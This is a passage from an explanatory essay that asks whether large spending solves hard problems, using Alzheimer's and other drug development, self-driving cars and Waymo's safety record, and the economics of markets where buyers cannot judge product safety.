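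Good proxies also tend to fall out of use. Researchers used animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure to find drugs that worked in people, those drugs became cheap generics, and companies lost interest in the diseases. Researchers keep using the bad models because the diseases they are meant to represent still need treatments. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomized trials in people. For stroke, it reports no evidence that animal results carry over, despite massive investment. Part of the industry's apparent decline in ability may therefore be a change in which diseases are left to treat.

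### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease is the hardest case for the argument from spending. More than 50 million people have dementia, most of them because of Alzheimer's, and under the break-even rule a market that large justifies investment even when success is unlikely. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues estimated that companies spent $42.5 billion on clinical development for the disease between 1995 and 2021, more than half of it on phase 3 trials. The American government also now spends nearly $4 billion a year on dementia research.

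For a long time, Alzheimer's drug development produced almost no successful treatments. Another analysis by Cummings and colleagues covered 413 trials of 244 compounds between 2002 and 2012. Only one compound, memantine, reached the market, a failure rate of 99.6 percent. Memantine modestly relieves symptoms but doesn't slow the disease.

Most of the effort went into amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. This was a reasonable choice, since some families inherit mutations that affect amyloid production and develop Alzheimer's unusually young. Researchers put those mutations into mice, which grew plaques and had memory problems, and many drugs helped the mice. But the mice lose far fewer brain cells than people with Alzheimer's do. Merck's drug verubecestat cut amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60 percent, but those patients declined as fast as patients on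 a placebo. In a second trial, of people at an earlier stage of the disease, patients on the drug did slightly worse than those on a placebo.

Two antibodies that clear the plaques have since done better. In the main trial of lecanemab, patients took the drug or a placebo for 18 months, and doctors rated their memory and everyday functioning on an 18-point scale. Patients on lecanemab got worse by 1.21 points and those on the placebo by 1.66, so the drug slowed the decline by 27 percent. If decline is steady, a patient after 18 months on lecanemab is about where an untreated patient is after 13 months. In donanemab's trial, which also lasted about 18 months, patients got worse by 1.72 points on the drug and 2.42 on the placebo, a slowing of 29 percent. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, which is usually mild but has killed a few patients.

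In one often-cited study, the smallest change that doctors considered meaningful was about 1 point for people with mild impairment and 1.6 for those with mild dementia. Differences of 0.45 and 0.7 points are smaller than either. Defenders of the drugs reply that the differences may grow with longer treatment, which is possible. Either way, donanemab clears almost all the plaque in most patients, and they still decline, so amyloid is at best part of what matters to them.

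Alzheimer's trials over the past year or so have produced both encouraging and disappointing results. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, its diabetes and obesity drug, had failed to slow the disease in two trials with about 3,800 people, although it had improved biological markers. Acumen's antibody sabirnetug lowered amyloid in a phase 2 trial but missed its main goal, and the company is dropping it (Walters, 2026, *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial*). A phase 3 trial of the pill AR1001 in 1,535 people gave mixed results (Walters, 2026, *Mixed Results From Phase 3 Data for AR1001 in Alzheimer Disease*).

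The most encouraging result is for Biogen's diranersen, which reduces the brain's production of tau, the other main protein involved in the disease. Volpe (2026) reports in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* that after 96 weeks, patients on the 60-milligram dose had declined 38 percent less than those who started on a placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale, more than either antibody achieved. These figures imply that treated patients still declined by about 1.8 points, and the others by about 2.9.

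This was a phase 2 trial, and higher doses did no better than the 60-milligram one. Nobody knows why, according to *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs* (Bell, 2026). When researchers try several doses and the best result gets the attention, that result will on average be somewhat too good, for the same reason that the best of several identical training runs was in Epoch AI's experiment. Even so, the effect grew between week 76 and week 96, and tau was a different target from amyloid. If a phase 3 trial confirms the result, it will count in favour of persistent spending, though it will have taken several decades and many billions of dollars.

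### Diseases that money did help to beat

Drug discovery has gone much better for some other diseases. Before 2011, patients with hepatitis C took interferon for up to a year, with miserable side effects, and about half were cured. Since 2014 they have been able to take pills for two or three months, and more than 95 percent are cured. A large reward certainly helped. Gilead paid about $11 billion for the small firm that had invented the most important of these drugs. But researchers also had good proxies. In 1999 a German laboratory got the virus's genetic material to copy itself in human cells in a dish, so chemists could see whether a molecule stopped the copying. In trials, a patient with no detectable virus twelve weeks after treatment was almost always cured for good, so companies could tell within months whether a drug worked, as they later could with Covid-19 vaccines.

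HIV treatment had a similar advantage, because doctors can measure the virus in a patient's blood. Combinations of three drugs arrived in 1996, and American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half the following year. People who start treatment early now live nearly as long as people without HIV, but the virus returns if they stop taking the drugs. The closest thing to a vaccine is lenacapavir, an injection that people take twice a year to avoid infection. In one trial, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught HIV.

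Cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with mucus, counts against the idea that the largest rewards bring solutions first. The United States has roughly 200 times as many people with Alzheimer's. But researchers found the gene that causes cystic fibrosis in 1989, and they could test drugs on airway cells from patients' lungs. A charity, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, paid for much of the early work when companies thought the market was too small. The three-drug combination Trikafta, approved in 2019, suits about 90 percent of patients and improved lung function in its main trial by about 14 percentage points. The other 10 percent mostly have mutations that leave the drugs nothing to repair. The drugs cost around $300,000 a year, so the market proved larger than companies had thought. Senior (2026), in *World preview 2026*, expects Trikafta's successor to be the world's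 twelfth best-selling drug in 2032.

Obesity drugs were disappointing for decades, and some were dangerous. The current ones came out of diabetes research. In their main trials, people lost about 15 percent of their weight on semaglutide and about 21 percent on the highest dose of tirzepatide. Weight is an excellent proxy because it is cheap to measure and close to what patients want to change. Semaglutide also reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease by 20 percent in people who already had heart disease. When people stop taking it, they regain most of the weight.

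| Problem | What drugs achieve | Early tests | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Cure over 95% of patients treated | Good | Solved |
| HIV | Near-normal lifespan with lifelong treatment | Good for treatment, poor for vaccines | Managed |
| Cystic fibrosis | Much better lungs for about 90% of patients | Good | Managed for most, open for the rest |
| Obesity | 15 to 21% weight loss during treatment | Good | Managed |
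| Alzheimer's disease | Decline about 30% slower | Poor | Open |
| Protecting the brain after a stroke | No reliable benefit | Poor | Open |

The grade for hepatitis C covers only the drugs. About 50 million people still had the virus in 2022, mostly because nobody had diagnosed or treated them, and developing more drugs will not fix that.

In this table the grades follow the quality of the tests much more closely than the size of the market. Hindsight may bias this comparison, because it is easy to call a test good once it has led to a drug. But some of the evidence was available in advance. Anyone following hepatitis C in 2000 could have seen that chemists had just acquired a much better way to test drugs, and anyone following Alzheimer's could have seen that drugs kept curing mice and failing in people. These facts would have been more useful to an outsider than the two budgets.

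Success can also draw money away from unsolved problems. Senior expects tirzepatide to earn over $70 billion a year by 2032, and says many of the next obesity drugs are more convenient or easier to tolerate than existing ones, but not more effective. Meanwhile, the number of new projects entering the industry's pipeline has fallen by 40 percent in five years. A company can sensibly develop the fifth obesity drug instead of the first drug that stops Alzheimer's, because it already knows that the biology behind obesity drugs works.

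### Drugs designed with AI

AI, which many people hope will do what decades of spending did not, has so far been associated with higher success rates in phase 1 trials but not in phase 2. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials by 2023. Nearly 90 percent of those that finished phase 1 passed, compared with a historical 40 to 65 percent, but only about 40 percent passed phase 2, the usual rate. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a phase 1 success rate of 75 percent for AI-enabled programs at small companies, well above the rate at similar companies without AI. The two groups did equally well in phase 2, and too few drugs had reached the end of phase 3 to compare. The sample was small, and success rates for the industry as a whole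 had not changed.

Predictive validity is a natural explanation. AI is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs well and that don't poison the liver, and phase 1 mostly tests for these properties. Phase 2 tests whether the company chose the right target, and most of these programs used AI to design a molecule for a known target. Using known targets may also account for some of the phase 1 advantage, because they are less likely to cause unexpected problems.

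An improvement in phase 1 is still worth having. In the decade to 2020, about 52 percent of drugs passed phase 1, 29 percent of those passed phase 2, 58 percent of those passed phase 3, and regulators approved 91 percent of the remainder. The overall success rate was about 8 percent. Raising the phase 1 rate to 75 percent would increase the overall rate to about 11 percent if the other rates stayed the same. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead would increase it to about 16 percent and save companies from more of the expensive failures.

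Individual drugs show the same division. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, had succeeded in phase 3. It blocks a protein that an approved drug had already shown to be a good target. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a harder test because the company used AI to find the target as well as the molecule. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients with a disease that scars the lungs, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. Drugs from other AI companies have failed in the usual ways. BenevolentAI's eczema drug did not work in phase 2, and Recursion gave up on a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after early signs of benefit faded.

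AI has not made drug development cheaper so far. Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* lists it as probably one of the causes of the rising cost per drug. Scannell expected only modest gains in the near term, because AI needs good data to learn from, and the data are worst for the diseases that still lack drugs. AI has improved a great deal since he wrote that, but a drug that finished phase 2 in 2025 was usually designed around 2020, so trial results so far are almost no evidence of what today's models can do.

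Better models may design better molecules, but they could help more by improving the proxies, for example by using genetic and medical records to work out which targets matter in people. If the proxies improve, success rates should start to rise in phase 2 trials.

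## Self-driving cars and the level of reliability required

Companies developing self-driving cars had a clearer target than drug companies, which often can't tell whether a drug works until they have spent years testing it in patients. Everyone can see when a car crashes, and spending on self-driving cars produced visible progress fairly early. The main trouble was with the threshold premise, because a car has to cope with almost everything it meets before its owner can remove the driver. Cars that drove well on most days were still very far from that level.

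### Where the $100 billion went

The best-known estimate of investment in driverless vehicles is $100 billion, from Chafkin's *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2022). Chafkin wrote that the money had mostly failed to move the industry forward. Anthony Levandowski, who co-founded Google's self-driving project in 2009, was one of the experts who agreed. He doubted that any other industry had put so much into research and delivered so little, according to Landymore's *Godfather of Self-Driving Cars Says the Tech Is Going Nowhere*.

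The figure probably goes back to the consultancy McKinsey, whose *Mobility’s future* estimates that investors put $206 billion into companies working on autonomous-vehicle technology and "smart mobility" between 2010 and 2020. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber received $83 billion of this, more than 80 percent of the smart mobility money. Smart mobility as a whole therefore received $83–104 billion, which leaves $102–123 billion for autonomous-vehicle technology.

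Most of that money didn't go to companies trying to build driverless cars. Chip makers received $51 billion and makers of driver-assistance parts $36 billion, which left between $15 billion and $36 billion for everyone else in the category. McKinsey's *Looking under the hood*, a later analysis, mentions $31.5 billion invested in Arm, which designs the processors in nearly all smartphones. SoftBank bought Arm for about that much in 2016, and the money went to Arm's previous shareholders, not to research on driving.

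In other ways the figure is too low. It leaves out carmakers' spending on their own projects, and probably much of Google's. McKinsey puts the carmakers' spending at more than $200 billion since 2014 for all the new technologies together, about 80 percent of it on electric vehicles. A reasonable guess is that companies had spent several tens of billions of dollars on driverless cars by 2022, but nobody seems to have counted properly.

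People have quoted the totals loosely ever since. The Daily Upside's *Crash dummies* attributes to McKinsey a figure of $200 billion received by self-driving technology by 2021, which appears to include the ride-hailing money. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* has since raised the firm's own total for autonomous technology to $231 billion, which still includes chip makers. Anyone who treats such a total as a measure of effort on one problem assumes the direction premise without checking it.

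### Forecasts and exits

Many of the companies spending this money also said when they expected to succeed.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: a car with no steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service by 2021 | Ford stopped funding the work in 2022 |
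| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost every Lyft ride in 2021 had a human driver |
| General Motors, 2017: robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars within about four years, enough for a million trips a day | In September 2026 Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California |
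| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla gave its first robotaxi rides to the public in 2025 |

These people knew more about the technology than nearly anyone else and were spending heavily on it, so an outsider could reasonably have treated their spending as a sign that it would succeed. They also had reasons to sound confident, such as wanting to attract engineers and investors. Google's engineers were right that somebody would do it, but they expected it to happen three years earlier than it did.

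Several companies gave up. Uber reportedly spent about $2.5 billion on self-driving before handing the unit over to Aurora in a deal announced in December 2020. Uber in effect paid Aurora to take the unit, since it invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. One of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to develop them itself.

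Cruise was the most expensive failure. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on it after buying it in 2016, and investors valued it at over $30 billion in 2021. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company hadn't been open with regulators about the dragging. General Motors ended the robotaxi project in December 2024, citing the time and money the project would need and growing competition.

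By then pessimism was common. In December 2023, the transport writer Christian Wolmar called driverless cars AI's greatest test and said it had "failed miserably", as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Self driving cars hit the wall* (2023). McKinsey surveyed 91 industry decision-makers in January 2025, and their expected dates for adoption had slipped again since 2023, according to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*.

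### Why the demonstrations came so early

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98 percent of a 2,849-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while the researchers on board worked the pedals. In 2008 Levandowski had a driverless car deliver a pizza in San Francisco, with a police escort. Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, remembers a ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014 that went perfectly. He thought then that the technology was very close.

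A demonstration mostly shows how a car performs in ordinary conditions. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average has a 97 percent chance of completing a 30-mile demonstration without one. But American drivers typically cover about 13,000 miles a year, and over that distance the car would make about 13 dangerous mistakes.

Human drivers set a very high standard of reliability, even though many of them drive badly. In the United States, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or one per 92 million miles. Some crashes kill several people, so fatal crashes are slightly rarer, at about one per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one fatal crash in four million hours, or more than 450 years of driving day and night. No demonstration is long enough to show that a self-driving car is that reliable.

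Ordinary driving also includes many situations that are each rare but together common, such as a mattress falling off a truck or a police officer directing traffic around a parade. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, said in 2025 that something a person might experience once in a lifetime happens to Waymo's cars every week or every month. This is easy to believe, because few people drive more than a million miles in their lives, and in the summer of 2026 Waymo's cars were driving about 2.6 million miles a week in California alone.

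An example shows why rare situations take so long to deal with. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation that a car can't handle, and that it meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. Together they cause a failure every 10,000 miles. In the first million miles of testing, the engineers will come across only about 95 kinds. If they fix all 95 perfectly, the car still fails about every 11,000 miles. Getting to one failure per 100,000 miles takes 23 million miles of testing, and getting to one per million miles takes another 23 million.

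The real tail is probably worse, because some situations are far rarer than others. Once engineers have dealt with the situations that occur every 10 million miles, they still have to find those that occur every 100 million, which takes about ten times as much driving. A larger fleet and good simulators help a lot. Software that can handle situations it has never encountered also helps, but researchers still find it hard to build with machine learning. In 2021 Drago Anguelov, then Waymo's head of research, said that handling cases with almost no examples was an open research problem.

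### The march of nines

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, Karpathy described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. Each extra nine cuts failures tenfold and, in his experience, takes about the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

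A car that makes a potentially fatal mistake every 100 miles needs six more nines of reliability to make one only every 100 million miles. At Karpathy's rate of roughly two years per nine, this would take about 12 years. Google's project began in 2009 and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public 11 years later, in 2020, but the starting point and Karpathy's figures are too rough for the close match to mean much.

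If he is right that each nine costs the same, the cost of reliability rises much less steeply than one might fear from the research fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, where each further improvement took more researchers than the last. A company that has paid for three nines can then work out roughly what another three will cost, and a rich one can probably afford them. This supports the argument from spending, provided that somebody keeps paying for long enough.

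The rule also explains why the forecasts were so bad. If a car needs seven nines of reliability, only about a seventh of the work is done when it can complete nine trips out of ten, even though it looks 90 percent finished. Karpathy says he is now very unimpressed by demos for this reason. He expects a large gap between demo and product wherever failures have serious consequences, including in software that other people depend on. AI agents have a similar problem on tasks with many steps.

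Karpathy's claim that each nine takes a constant amount of work is still one engineer's rule of thumb. He didn't define what counts as a failure, and he wasn't sure how many nines his own team had achieved. The long-tail example suggests that the claim is plausible when test driving grows along with the fleet, but too optimistic otherwise.

### How many miles show that a car is safe enough

Even a car that has reached the threshold needs a long record to prove it. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long. Suppose a car has a probability F of causing a death in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

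(1 − F)ⁿ.

If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, F would be 1.09 in 100 million. To reject that possibility with 95 percent confidence, the cars must complete a run so long that equally dangerous cars would manage it only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The cars would drive about 275 million miles in that time, and nobody could die. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

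The injury rate is much easier to test than the death rate because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Around four million miles without an injury would be enough.

Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that Kalra and Paddock ignored two papers on aircraft software that had reached similar conclusions more than twenty years earlier. In the same discussion, the safety engineer Philip Koopman says that researchers have since found many further limits to such calculations. An important one is that companies keep changing the software. Strictly speaking, miles driven by last year's version are evidence only about that version, because an update could introduce a new fault.

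Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove a car's safety by test driving before putting it on sale. Waymo instead offered rides first and collected most of its miles from the service. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and they must have passed 275 million within weeks. But people had died in at least two crashes involving those cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and in September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of another Waymo. The software was probably not to blame for either crash, but human crash statistics also include drivers who weren't at fault. At the average human rate there would have been about three deaths over that distance, and the difference between two and three is too small to show which is safer. Waymo says it hasn't driven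 far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths.

### What Waymo's record shows

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human crashes in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. For the count of all injuries, it assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. The approximate crash counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

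| Crashes up to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously hurt or killed | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Anybody hurt at all | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Three crashes is a small sample, but even a fleet that averaged nine such crashes over this distance would have about 85 percent fewer than human drivers. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, where its advantage over human drivers is smallest, at 48 percent. Its injury crashes at intersections are 96 percent rarer than those of human drivers. Left turns across traffic, which Landymore described as a longstanding weakness of self-driving cars, no longer seem to be much of a problem for Waymo.

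Waymo is judging its own product here, but it uses crash reports that federal law requires, publishes the data and has published its method in peer-reviewed journals. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models. The remaining objections might reduce Waymo's advantage somewhat, but it is hard to see how they could reverse it.

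### The service in late 2026

Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo had opened in 14 American cities by September 2026. Its whole fleet is 4,488 cars. Hubbard (2026) finds in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But the total for July to September was 3 percent below the previous quarter.

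Waymo's cars operate only inside areas it has chosen and mapped. Before it starts in Germany, for example, it plans to map the streets and test the cars with specialist drivers at the wheel (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). The areas are growing quickly. In October Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). In August it also got permission to expand across much of urban California, though Hubbard regards the area in its latest filing as a statement of intent.

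Remote workers still help the cars. When a car can't determine what to do, such as which lane to use, it can stop and request help. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California between July and September, about one every 206 miles. Karpathy suspects that companies have moved the driver out of passengers' sight more than they have removed the driver. But if each stop takes five minutes of a worker's time, an average of only six people would be on duty at any moment. The true number must be higher, because requests come in bursts. When a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights in December 2025, many cars requested help at once, and some blocked the road while waiting.

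Passengers get the car and the remote helper together, so remote help doesn't make the safety figures misleading. That help matters more for costs, and it is still unclear whether Waymo can make money. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a rider between July and September, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars for new areas.

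Alphabet, which owns Waymo, doesn't publish Waymo's profits. At $20 a ride, September's rides in California would bring in about $31 million, or $370 million over a year. The part of Alphabet that contains Waymo lost $4.4 billion in 2024, and Waymo raised another $16 billion in February 2026. Waymo is introducing a cheaper vehicle, the Ojai, and had about 300 of them in service in August, according to *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

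Other companies have driverless services too. Tesla began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it started giving some rides without one. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide each run large fleets. Because Chinese companies have also got past the demonstration stage, it is less likely that Waymo's success was a fluke.

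### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show some of the long tail of rare situations that its cars still handled badly. In May it recalled 3,791 cars because the software could let them drive into flooded roads at higher speeds, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). In June it recalled thousands of cars because some had passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways, and it gradually returned them over the summer after updating the software. The company's account of the fix is available from the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026).

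The fix was not enough, and in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then issued two recalls covering its entire fleet, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cars had entered closed lanes 11 times, and Waymo has no final remedy yet, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

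Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or an injury connected with the closed lanes, and 11 entries into them in millions of miles of driving is a low rate. But a car that drives fast towards road workers could easily kill several of them, and a person who had seen the cones would rarely make that mistake. Because the software makes different mistakes from people, it can have a good average record and still have a fault that reasonably alarms regulators.

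Waymo immediately responded to the floods and to both freeway problems by limiting where or when its cars could drive. This is sensible, and it is one reason the injury record is so good. It also makes the threshold easier to reach, because a company that can keep its cars away from floods doesn't need them to handle floods. The limits can also become tighter, as they did in California, where Waymo's cars could do less in November than in October.

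### Has anyone solved it?

People who agree on nearly all of these facts still disagree about whether the money worked. Optimists say it did, several years late. The public can ride in driverless cars in 14 cities, and these cars are much less likely than human drivers to hurt anyone. Pessimists say the general problem is as open as before, and that Waymo has found an expensive way to avoid it.

Yarrow Bouchard, who also doubted that anyone can predict new ideas from funding, argued the pessimistic case in December 2025, mostly from what companies do. Many had stopped working on self-driving cars. Waymo had announced deals for up to 82,000 vehicles in 2018 but had only about 2,000 in service seven years later, and Bouchard asked why it wouldn't deploy far more if the problem were solved. Alphabet had also sold part of Waymo to outside investors, although it could easily have afforded to keep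 full ownership. Bouchard suspected that Waymo's engineers were adapting the system to every street by hand, which they could never do for the whole world, and thought that Waymo might lose money indefinitely or be shut down like Cruise.

Tesla was important to this case because it had huge amounts of driving data from customers' cars, which Bouchard had once expected to produce software that could drive anywhere. Bouchard took the slow progress as evidence that more data wouldn't solve the problem. One reader objected that the computers in Tesla's cars had too little memory for a large model, so nobody had tested the idea properly. Bouchard replied that Tesla could put much better computers in a few test cars, and would surely show off the results if they were good. This reply is fair but not conclusive, because Tesla might not want to develop software that its customers' cars can't run.

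The past year has weakened parts of Bouchard's argument, and Wolmar's 2023 verdict looks even weaker. Since August 2025, Waymo has more than doubled its fleet and gone from five cities to 14. If preparing a new city still took an enormous amount of handwork, Waymo could hardly have added nine in nine months. The exits were also weaker evidence than they seemed. General Motors named competition as one of its reasons, and a company that thinks a rival is winning may quit even if the problem can be solved.

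Other parts have held up. Waymo still relies on maps, remote helpers and limits on where its cars go, and 4,488 cars is far fewer than 82,000. The recalls also support Bouchard's point about rare situations. Snow may be the next good test, because Waymo opened to the public in snowy Denver in September 2026.

Most of the remaining disagreement disappears once people say what they mean by "solved".

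| Meaning of "solved" | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, in chosen areas | Yes |
| Hurts fewer people than human drivers on the same streets | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Kills fewer people than human drivers | Probably, but the miles are too few to show it |
| Makes a profit | Not shown |
| Drives wherever and whenever a competent person can, without remote help | No |

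Karpathy has the last meaning in mind, or something close to it. He says the end is "not near yet" because he is thinking of self-driving on such a scale that people don't need a driving licence. The problem is open by that standard but solved for somebody who wants to get across Phoenix, so "solved within limits" is the best grade. Anyone who uses self-driving cars as a precedent for another problem needs to say which standard the comparison depends on.

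The total spent is also a poor guide to what any one company achieved. *I lost my license*, by Marcus, repeats a tally of the companies that spent the $100 billion, in which six had gone out of business, three were struggling and only a few were still competing. General Motors spent over $10 billion on Cruise and has no robotaxis. Waymo had raised about $11 billion by the end of 2024, on top of what Google spent earlier, and runs the largest service in the United States. The sums are similar, so money can't explain the difference. Waymo started earlier, expanded more cautiously and had a patient owner, but such advantages are easy to pick out afterwards, and in 2021 many well-informed investors thought Cruise was nearly as promising.

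An outsider who predicted in 2016 that somebody would eventually build a self-driving car would have been right. The spending looked just as encouraging for two predictions that turned out to be wrong, that Ford would build one and that somebody would build one that could drive everywhere by 2021.

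## When buyers do not pay for safety

Passengers hear about robotaxi crashes and can easily stop using a company whose cars hurt people. People who expect the market to make a technology safe tend to assume that customers will hear about most faults and can easily leave because of them. If a company fixes whatever its customers notice and pay for, the third premise, that progress will be on the problem in question, needs no separate argument.

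Companies often have a commercial reason to deal with faults in their products, which is why Microsoft withdrew Tay and Meta withdrew Galactica so quickly. But economists have described four situations in which a company can spend heavily on its product and still leave a serious fault alone. Customers may not be able to detect the fault, the harm may fall on other people, the harm may be more than the company could pay for, or fixing the fault may take time that the company would rather use to beat its rivals.

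### Quality that buyers cannot judge

Akerlof explained why good used cars are hard to sell in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Anderson and Moore give a simple version of the argument in *The Economics of Information Security*. In their example, a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an average car will offer $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car for that. Only the bad cars stay on the market, and the price falls to about $1,000.

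Akerlof's own example is more extreme. The quality of the cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every sale would leave both better off. But at a price p (up to 2), only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell, which makes the average quality on offer p/2. To a buyer, that average car is worth

1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p,

which is less than the price. So nobody buys a car at any price.

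Safety can disappear from a market in the same way. If removing a hidden fault costs a company $10 per customer and is worth $30 to each of them, the company should remove it. But if customers can't tell whether it has, they will pay the same either way, and removing the fault leaves the company $10 per customer worse off.

Akerlof accepts the usual reply that companies have reputations to protect, and lists brand names among the remedies, along with guarantees and licences. A brand name works because customers can stop buying once they find out a product is bad. That takes a few weeks with a used car, but with some goods it may never happen. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called such goods credence goods. For example, a driver whose car runs again can't tell whether the mechanic needed to replace the gearbox. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive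 Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, cite a finding that people in the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations on average than doctors and their relatives, presumably because doctors are harder to persuade to have unnecessary surgery.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested several remedies on 936 people who played sellers and customers in a laboratory. Each customer had a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller could tell which. The seller provided a cheap or an expensive treatment, and the cheap one did nothing for a serious problem. The market did much better when the rules made sellers liable, meaning they had to provide a treatment that worked. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Competition between sellers lowered prices, but without liability sellers still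 often provided a treatment that didn't work.

This weakens the case for relying on reputation or competition. The finding may be a little too pessimistic, because customers in the experiment knew only how a seller had treated them and couldn't read other customers' reviews. On the other hand, liability was automatic in the laboratory, while a real customer has to realise that something went wrong and prove it in court.

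### Harm to other people

Even perfectly informed customers won't pay much to prevent harm to strangers. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson repeats an example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own machine, but is unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon.

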